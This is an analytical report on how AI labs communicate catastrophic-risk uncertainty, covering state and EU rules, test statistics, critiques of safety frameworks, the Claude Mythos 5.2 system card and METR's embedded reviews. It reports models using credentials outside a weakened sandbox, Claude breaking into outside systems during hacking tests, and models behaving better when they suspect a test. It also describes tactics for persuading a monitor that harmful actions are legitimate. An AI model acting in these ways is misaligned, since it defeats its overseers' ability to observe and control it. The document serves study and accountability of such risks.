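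The exception protects honest mistakes, but how far it protects overprecision is unclear. In the earlier example, a lab ran 20 trials, saw 20 failures and announced that its model was below a 10% threshold. Its staff may have sincerely believed this, which would satisfy the first half of the exception. But the evidence left about an 11% chance that the model was above the threshold, and the law doesn't define what is reasonable. A prosecutor could argue that an unqualified denial was unreasonable when the lab could easily have reported the number of trials. The lab could answer that most experts would have reached the same conclusion. Stating the uncertainty would avoid this dispute, which gives labs a modest legal reason to be calibrated.

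SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives AI labs a reason to say less. Commenters debated this under the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One pointed out that labs already had an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another argued that the ban does more good than harm if the law also requires labs to disclose enough detail. The transparency report is supposed to ensure this, but a lab can meet the requirement with summaries.

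The duty to follow a published framework creates a similar problem. A lab that promises to pause training if a model passes a certain test breaks the law if it keeps training after the model passes. A lab that promises to "consider appropriate measures" faces much less legal risk. The law does make it harder to hide that a result exists. A lab may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers then know that something is missing, so the lab can rely less on the kind of silence that Dye's model explains.

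### New York and Connecticut

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law copies most of California's, including the ban on false statements and the exception for good faith. But it requires a lab's framework to describe "in detail" how the lab handles each subject, which makes vague promises harder to defend. It also lets the state's financial regulator write further rules, so New York could later require more precise statements than the law does.

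New York's law differs most from California's on accidents and other serious incidents. California gives a lab 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a lab there can't wait until it is certain. Both states let the lab correct its report later, which makes an early, uncertain account less risky.

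Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), requires large labs to have a channel by January 1, 2027 through which employees who work on serious risks can anonymously report a danger they believe in good faith to be real. The company must share each report with its officers and directors at least quarterly, unless the report accuses them personally. Pao, Brien and Quinn instead describe the requirement as a summary. California requires a similar channel.

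An employee doesn't need to be certain to use the channel, and the company doesn't have to decide whether the employee is right before directors see the report. In the Cruise case, Barra's defense worked because nothing showed that detailed evidence had reached her. Lab directors who had read a dozen reports of a particular danger would find it harder to claim ignorance. The reports' value as evidence in other lawsuits may deter labs more than Connecticut's own penalty, which is at most $1,000 per violation.

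### Does it pay to write the risk down?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lab should keep thorough records of danger, although a lawyer might conclude from all this that it should keep as few as it can. In a US negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and following common practice isn't always enough. The paper cites a 1932 ruling that held a tugboat's owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio. Most tugboats had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A lab with thorough records can show that it looked for dangers and took precautions. The paper also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry which suggest that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability.

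Both positions can be right because they concern different lawsuits. A lab can use records of its precautions to defend itself against someone its model has injured, while investors who were told a more optimistic story can use its records of danger against it. A lab that writes "we put the chance at 5% to 20%" in an internal memo and "we are confident in the model's safety" in public has created evidence against itself. The memo is much less damaging if the lab also publishes the range. Publishing it still carries some legal risk, because the range could help an injured person show that the lab knew of the danger.

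### Europe's demand for a decision

The European Union asks for a firmer answer than the US states do. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kierans and colleagues point out that the law leaves much unclear about which other models qualify.

Companies can show they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety requires a lab to set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable. Before release, the lab must decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, meets those criteria. If any of them doesn't, the lab can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

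The code does allow for doubt in that decision. The lab must include a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and safeguards. In its report to the EU's AI Office, it must justify its conclusion and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to Manski's advice to make a decision while being open about the uncertainty behind it. But a lab can release its product only if it finds the risk acceptable, so the pressure to reach a reassuring conclusion is also strongest here. The full report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so fewer people can check whether the safety margin was wide enough.

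| Law or code | Where it demands a determination | Where it allows uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The lab must publish the results of its risk assessments | The result can be that the lab does not know |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | A reasonable belief is enough to trigger an incident report |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No finding about risk required | Employees can report a danger without proving it |
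| EU code of practice | The lab must decide whether the risk is acceptable | The decision must include a safety margin |

### Who has been punished so far

Regulators have mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said the tool was only 53% accurate in testing. The claim was easy to disprove because it gave a specific figure that anyone could test.

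Investors' lawsuits follow the same pattern. Pao, Waxman and Piroli sort most AI-related suits into claims that a company lacked the AI it advertised, claims that its AI worked badly, and ordinary fraud claims that happen to involve AI. Investors filed seven such suits in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Pao, Brien and Quinn cite Cornerstone Research figures showing 16 in 2025.

An overconfident statement about catastrophic risk is much harder to punish. Investors must show that a falsehood cost them money, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. Unless an accident or a leak exposes the overstatement, they have no loss to sue over.

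State law can punish false reassurance even when there has been no accident or fall in the share price. But under SB 53 only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and $1 million is about a thousandth of one percent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A lab that expected to gain from a firm claim would rarely say less because of fines this size, although bad publicity and the investor suits that might follow could cost it far more.

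A lab's misstatements may be more likely to be exposed than they used to be, because its own staff can report them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now go to the authorities when they believe a large lab has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework. Employees are often the only people outside management who know both what a lab's tests found and what it told the public.

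## The labs' own safety documents: do the results support the conclusions?

A system card contains both test results and a conclusion about risk, so outsiders can check whether the results support the conclusion without internal access to the lab. This check matters most when a lab concludes that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because the lab can then release the model with weaker safeguards.

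### How a lab rules out a danger

A lab starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to do harm and how. It then picks a test that stands in for part of that account, runs the AI model on it, compares the score with a threshold and draws a conclusion. The table applies these steps to the earlier virology example and lists the assumption behind each one.

| Step | Example | What the lab has to assume |
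|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice tries to make a known pathogen | No other route to harm matters as much |
| Test | Questions about failed laboratory experiments | The questions cover the skills that novices lack |
| Score | 62% correct | Nobody else could get much more out of the model |
| Threshold | 70% correct | A model that scores less gives novices little real help |
| Conclusion | "The model does not reach the threshold" | All of the above |

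In 2025 the largest labs often didn't state the threshold they judged their results against, or didn't explain why they chose it. That spring, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. Of the four tests it published, OpenAI considered one nearly too easy to be useful because its o3 model did so well, and OpenAI's models matched or beat human experts on the other three. The company didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

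Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area because it did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages. The scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had relied on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

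All three conclusions may have been correct. But the companies presented the scores as the reason to believe these conclusions, and a reader could not draw them from the scores without also trusting the company's judgment.

### What the model did and what it can do

A test shows what a model did with particular prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Someone who prepares the model better may get much better results. In a test of AI research, Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score was about 0.72.

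Benchmark scores can differ more between testers than between models. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the previous version at 0.21. METR, an outside evaluator, had already scored that previous version at 0.51. The two testers' scores for the same model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

Meta had a similar problem with its hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that its model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests gave no good reason to believe this. Meta would probably have cleared a dangerous model based on the same tests.

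A test also fails to set an upper limit on a model's abilities when the model does too well on it. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, and could not get one. It still judged that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. METR admitted that its tests could not settle the question and kept "likely" in its conclusion so readers could see how much of the answer was judgment.

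### How many clean tests a claim needs

For some dangers, the lab wants to know how often a model does something harmful. Suppose it runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The lab can rule out any rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

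| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the lab can claim to be below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the earlier example of 20 clean trials, the exact limit is about 14%, so the lab could not claim at this level of confidence that novices' success rate was below its threshold of 10%. It would have needed 29 clean trials. If a lab sees one failure in 300 tests, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. It would need roughly 470 tests with no more than one failure to bring that limit back down to 1%.

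Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. If customers gave a model 10 million tasks a day, it would fail at 1,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a lab writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, it has run 300 tests, but the model may treat all ten versions of a scenario alike. The results would then support a limit closer to 10% than 1%.

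It also assumes that the lab notices every failure. If its checks catch only a share *s* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(*ns*), so a lab that catches half of them needs twice as many tests to support the same limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a lab can miss failures. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, the company reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them.

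Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Finding every known case is reassuring, but a search that caught only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known cases may also have been the easiest to find.

These limits apply outside the laboratory only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Someone with a 1% chance of getting past a filter on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and can then share the prompt that worked. A model with a harmful aim that behaved harmlessly whenever it detected signs of a test could pass 30,000 tests as easily as a harmless model.

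### What reviewers found in the safety frameworks

The labs set their thresholds in their safety frameworks, so several groups have studied how those frameworks are worded. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with risk management in older industries. The researchers concentrated on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which they considered the strongest.

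One method Collman and colleagues used was to restore qualifiers that companies had left out. They changed Google DeepMind's description of what it would do with models "reaching" a dangerous level of ability to models "assessed as reaching" it. They added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. These qualifiers matter because a model can have an ability that the lab failed to find. Collman and colleagues found that all five companies failed to allow properly for this possibility, and that several treated a test score as the upper limit of a model's ability when it is a lower limit.

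They also found a much broader claim to rule out risk: Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no danger it wasn't testing for posed a substantial risk. In the same document, it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that danger well enough. Without that understanding, Anthropic could not know that the danger was small.

None of the five frameworks included a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues want the labs to publish numbers even when these are guesses, as NASA often does for catastrophic failures, so that critics can challenge them. The experiments on advice suggest a drawback, since adding a range made even random advice more persuasive. A lab would also need to explain where its number came from.

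The MIRI researchers believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they suspect that labs avoid honest estimates because these would scare off investors and alarm legislators. The missing probabilities are consistent with that explanation, but also with the labs not knowing how to estimate them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

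All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance.

Collman and colleagues accuse the labs of too much confidence, while Stelling and colleagues accuse them of vagueness. Both can be right about the same document, because a lab can be completely certain that its model's risk is "acceptable" without ever defining the word.

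The scores also have limits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had put a commitment in writing, which doesn't show that the commitment was good or that the company kept it. They all worked at SaferAI and based their criteria on an earlier framework by one of them. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which they cite, uses 33 indicators to cover companies' safety practices more broadly, but examines their safety frameworks in less detail.

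Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to limit what a lab can claim according to how much of the evidence it lets others see. A researcher submitting a paper to the NeurIPS conference would have to list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it. If the evidence was public, the paper could make the claim in full. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a confidential panel could examine it, and the paper could make a qualified claim. If nobody outside the lab could see the evidence, the claim could appear only as background, not as support for arguing that a model was below a threshold or safe to release.

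This would make stated confidence depend on evidence, which most transparency rules don't attempt. But labs publish system cards on their own websites, which a conference doesn't control. Even cooperative labs would have to change a great deal. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the tests that mattered most for safety, and Anthropic had blacked out important parts of the risk assessment.

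The labs have answered some of this criticism by rewriting their policies. The MIRI researchers had read OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced in the month their essay came out. OpenAI's current governance framework treats a one-time test as a lower bound. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the top score of 34%. The new version dropped a commitment to pause but requires the company to state the risk that remains after safeguards. The 2025 studies are therefore a poor guide to these two companies' current frameworks, but readers can still use them as a list of questions to ask about a recent claim.

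### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the word "low"

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In the system card, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and presented this as an update to its previous risk report.

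Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (August 2026) built its argument from eight claims. One was that the company's models were "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything they do. The report supported this claim with four narrower judgments: such misalignment was "unlikely" given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given what happened when researchers designed training to produce it, "somewhat unlikely" to have been caused by the actual training, and "unlikely" given the results of the company's alignment tests.

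Whether four judgments like these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each "unlikely" would by itself lower that to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" to 35%. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, together they lower the chance to about 2%. But if a model could fool all four methods in the same way, the chance could stay close to 20%. Anthropic listed two limitations of its argument that would each weaken several of the judgments at once: models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and they might recognize tests more often. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

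According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A company that chose its words only to reassure people would have had no reason to make that change.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The drop from 39% is a large improvement, far too big to be due to chance in any reasonably large test. The difference from Opus 5.5 is probably due to chance, since even with 1,000 scenarios the margin of error would be about one percentage point either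 way.

It's harder to tell what 3.1% means for real use. Because the sandbox was weak, the figure measures how often the model takes an opening, and a well-built sandbox would offer fewer. That makes the model look worse than it would in ordinary use. The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test, which would have the opposite effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and it might consider the possibility just as often in ordinary use. If it does, its behavior in tests could still be a fair guide to its behavior elsewhere. Checking this would require the same figure for ordinary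 use.

Anthropic's own, stricter measure counts the tests in which a model's internal activity suggests that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43% of transcripts in an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result, or even in which direction.

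An outside experiment suggests that the change could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment in which the model had an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if suspicion had reduced the sandbox violations by the same factor, the rate for an unsuspecting model would be about 15% instead of 3.1%. Nobody knows whether the factor carries over, and without an estimate from Anthropic, readers can't tell whether the right figure is closer to 3% or 15%.

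Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 covers help with known ones). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence. Participants, some of them experts, had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research problems, and graders then scored their reports. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

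Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but wants to know what number would have put it above. Critics could have made the same complaint about the 2025 biology tests, in which one measure nearly doubled and the conclusion stayed the same. That conclusion may well have been right, given the low scores for feasibility, but readers can't predict how much further the numbers can rise before it changes.

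Mowshowitz disagrees outright with Anthropic on a third question, whether AI has sped up the company's own research enough to cross a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In early November METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. If METR was measuring the same thing, its best estimate was just below the threshold and the top of its range was well above it. Evidence like that supports "probably not yet" at most, but Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold.

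A week earlier, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Both statements could be true, but the system card's conclusion, read alone, gives a calmer impression than the amended prospectus.

The card also contains a more careful statement on a related question. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, and the published version still included the uncertainty. So a lab can release a model with a hedged conclusion in its system card.

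### From "it is not capable" to "we cannot rule it out"

Until spring 2025, labs mostly argued that their models were safe because they weren't capable of much harm. Anthropic was the first to stop making this argument about biological weapons, when it released Opus 4 that May. By August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also accepted that their best models might give substantial help to extremists. The newer wording appears in the system card for Opus 5.5, where Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This describes the company's decision, so it can be true whether or not the model has those capabilities.

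Such wording leaves the factual question open, so it conveys uncertainty better than a claim that rules something out. The lab also has less reason to explain away a worrying test result, because it has already accepted the consequences.

A lab that can't say its model is harmless has to say that its safeguards work, and it can overclaim about those too. In 2025 the labs relied on filters to block dangerous answers and on security to prevent theft of the models. xAI stated, without giving evidence, that its security was sufficient to stop theft by a motivated attacker who was not working for a government. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without specifying which attackers it could stop. Anthropic claimed protection against most attackers, but its standard did not cover theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the models, an exception it had added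 shortly before it had to meet the standard.

Outsiders can check claims about filters more easily than claims about security. Anyone with an account can try to get a dangerous answer, and a success is hard to deny. xAI reported that its model answered almost no harmful requests even without extra filters, yet the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. Nobody outside a lab can safely try to steal its models, and a lab that published its defenses in detail would help thieves. When a lab bases its argument on its security instead of its model's abilities, outsiders can no longer see part of the evidence.

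A lab can also move its firm claim up to the next threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, for which it already has safeguards, and still rules out CB-2. An honest lab would do this, because models reach the lower threshold first. A cynic would expect it too, because saying "we cannot rule it out" has more serious consequences for a lab when the safeguards aren't yet in place. Anthropic also acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2 in the card for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is better evidence against the cynical view, because it led the company to pause some of its own work.

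### Safety cases

OpenAI has gone further by adopting safety cases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and again before release. A safety case should make a rule-out claim easier to check, because the lab must write down the steps that the 2025 system cards left out.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces have used them since. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that the developer has already finished. As Feakins and colleagues put it, an aircraft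 is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of that process.

One published AI safety case template also offers test results as support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. A lab that filled in such a template would have a longer document than a system card, but with the same gap. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a safety case that only confirms a decision someone has already made.

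This criticism concerns research proposals, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's safety cases have the same faults. It may also set a standard that AI labs can't yet meet. An engineer can explain which part of an engine keeps a broken blade from escaping, but an AI developer trains a model on a huge amount of data and usually can't trace a behavior to a specific decision. Labs may therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, which is a reason for them to state their conclusions with less confidence.

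A safety case can also hide uncertainty in how it combines claims. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the lab is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Backup safeguards can reduce risk, but the size of the reduction depends on whether their failures are independent. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past both.

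For hidden misalignment, the hardest part is finding evidence strong enough to support a very low probability. If reviewers put the chance that a model has concealed harmful aims at 3%, and the lab wants to claim that it is below 0.25%, the lab needs evidence about 12 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. A harmful model that recognizes a test is nearly as likely to behave well as a harmless one, so good behavior in that test barely changes the 3%. The lab would need other evidence, perhaps from reading the model's internal activity or showing that its controls would stop a harmful model from doing much damage. Without such evidence, an accurate safety case would still put the chance of misalignment at about 3%, and OpenAI's reviewers would have to decide whether to release the model anyway.

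## Boards, insiders and outside reviewers: what they saw that the public did not

A few people can compare what a lab tells the public about risk with evidence it keeps private. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done this for Anthropic several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unpublished drafts and other company material, and more reviews followed in 2026. Directors and employees also see private evidence, but they tend to describe it publicly only after falling out with the lab.

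### Right about the risk, on weak grounds

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's finding that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

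A lab and a reviewer can reach the same estimate of a risk even if they disagree about almost all the assumptions used to reach it. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that has harmful aims, is capable enough to act on them and gets past the safeguards. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Lab's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has harmful aims | 5% | 20% |
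| Chance that it is capable enough | 50% | 2.5% |
| Chance that it gets past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Overall risk if the next model is certainly capable enough | 0.5% | 10% |

Anthropic and METR would both call today's risk low, but METR's estimate for the next model is 20 times Anthropic's. If METR is right about why the July models were safe, that reason for reassurance weakens each time Anthropic trains a more capable model. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 by the time the review came out.

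*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes METR's specific objections. Anthropic had used a benchmark to argue that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. METR considered the benchmark a poor guide to whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring, because the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Such tactics later turned up in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, in which a model behaves badly only in particular situations that nobody has identified in advance.

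The private version of Anthropic's report contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also saw a higher risk from two ways a model could sabotage safety research. Withholding the examples made Anthropic look safer, whatever its reason for doing so. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and test its whole monitoring system by attacking it.

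Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved a method, but did not change any conclusions. An earlier dispute seems to have had more effect on Anthropic's own report. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public version that METR's updated review anticipated.

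### "Not yet" in public, "plausible" in private

The clearest known difference between Anthropic's private and public accounts is about how much AI has sped up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above two "plausible".

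The public sentence accurately reports the company's best guess but omits the doubt, a simple form of overprecision. The omission mattered because extra requirements begin at a doubling. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be about even. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

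Anthropic had a respectable reason to keep its estimate private, since rivals would like to know how quickly its research is speeding up. But it could have made its uncertainty clear by writing "probably not yet by a factor of 2" without giving away anything useful. Still, this is one sentence in a 186-page report, and Anthropic volunteered unflattering facts elsewhere in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

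METR published its own estimate of the speedup in November and stated how uncertain it was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3. METR's main measurement, 1.9 times the earlier rate, had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speedup from AI alone at about 1.7. That is below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could plausibly meet it.

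The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means.

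### What reviewers can see and publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It doesn't get customer data or legally privileged material, and normally doesn't see the internal design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

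METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company can still require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and that it decides what belongs in them. METR can say publicly what access it got, and its statements may be the only sign outsiders have that a finding is missing.

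OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with METR's two most recent assessments of Anthropic.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the lab can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto or redact (Anthropic did neither) |
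| METR, on the speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact nonpublic information (Anthropic removed most of the key evidence) |
| METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Redact within set categories |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

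Anthropic compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank can't remove its examiners, and SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. SE Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, apart from free use of the company's models, and its published criticism suggests that these ties haven't made it reluctant to speak up. The doubt about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer who can lose access has a reason to use it cautiously, and readers would have trouble noticing this caution.

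Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator include not depending financially on the company, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models because the independent fund it would prefer to use doesn't exist. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

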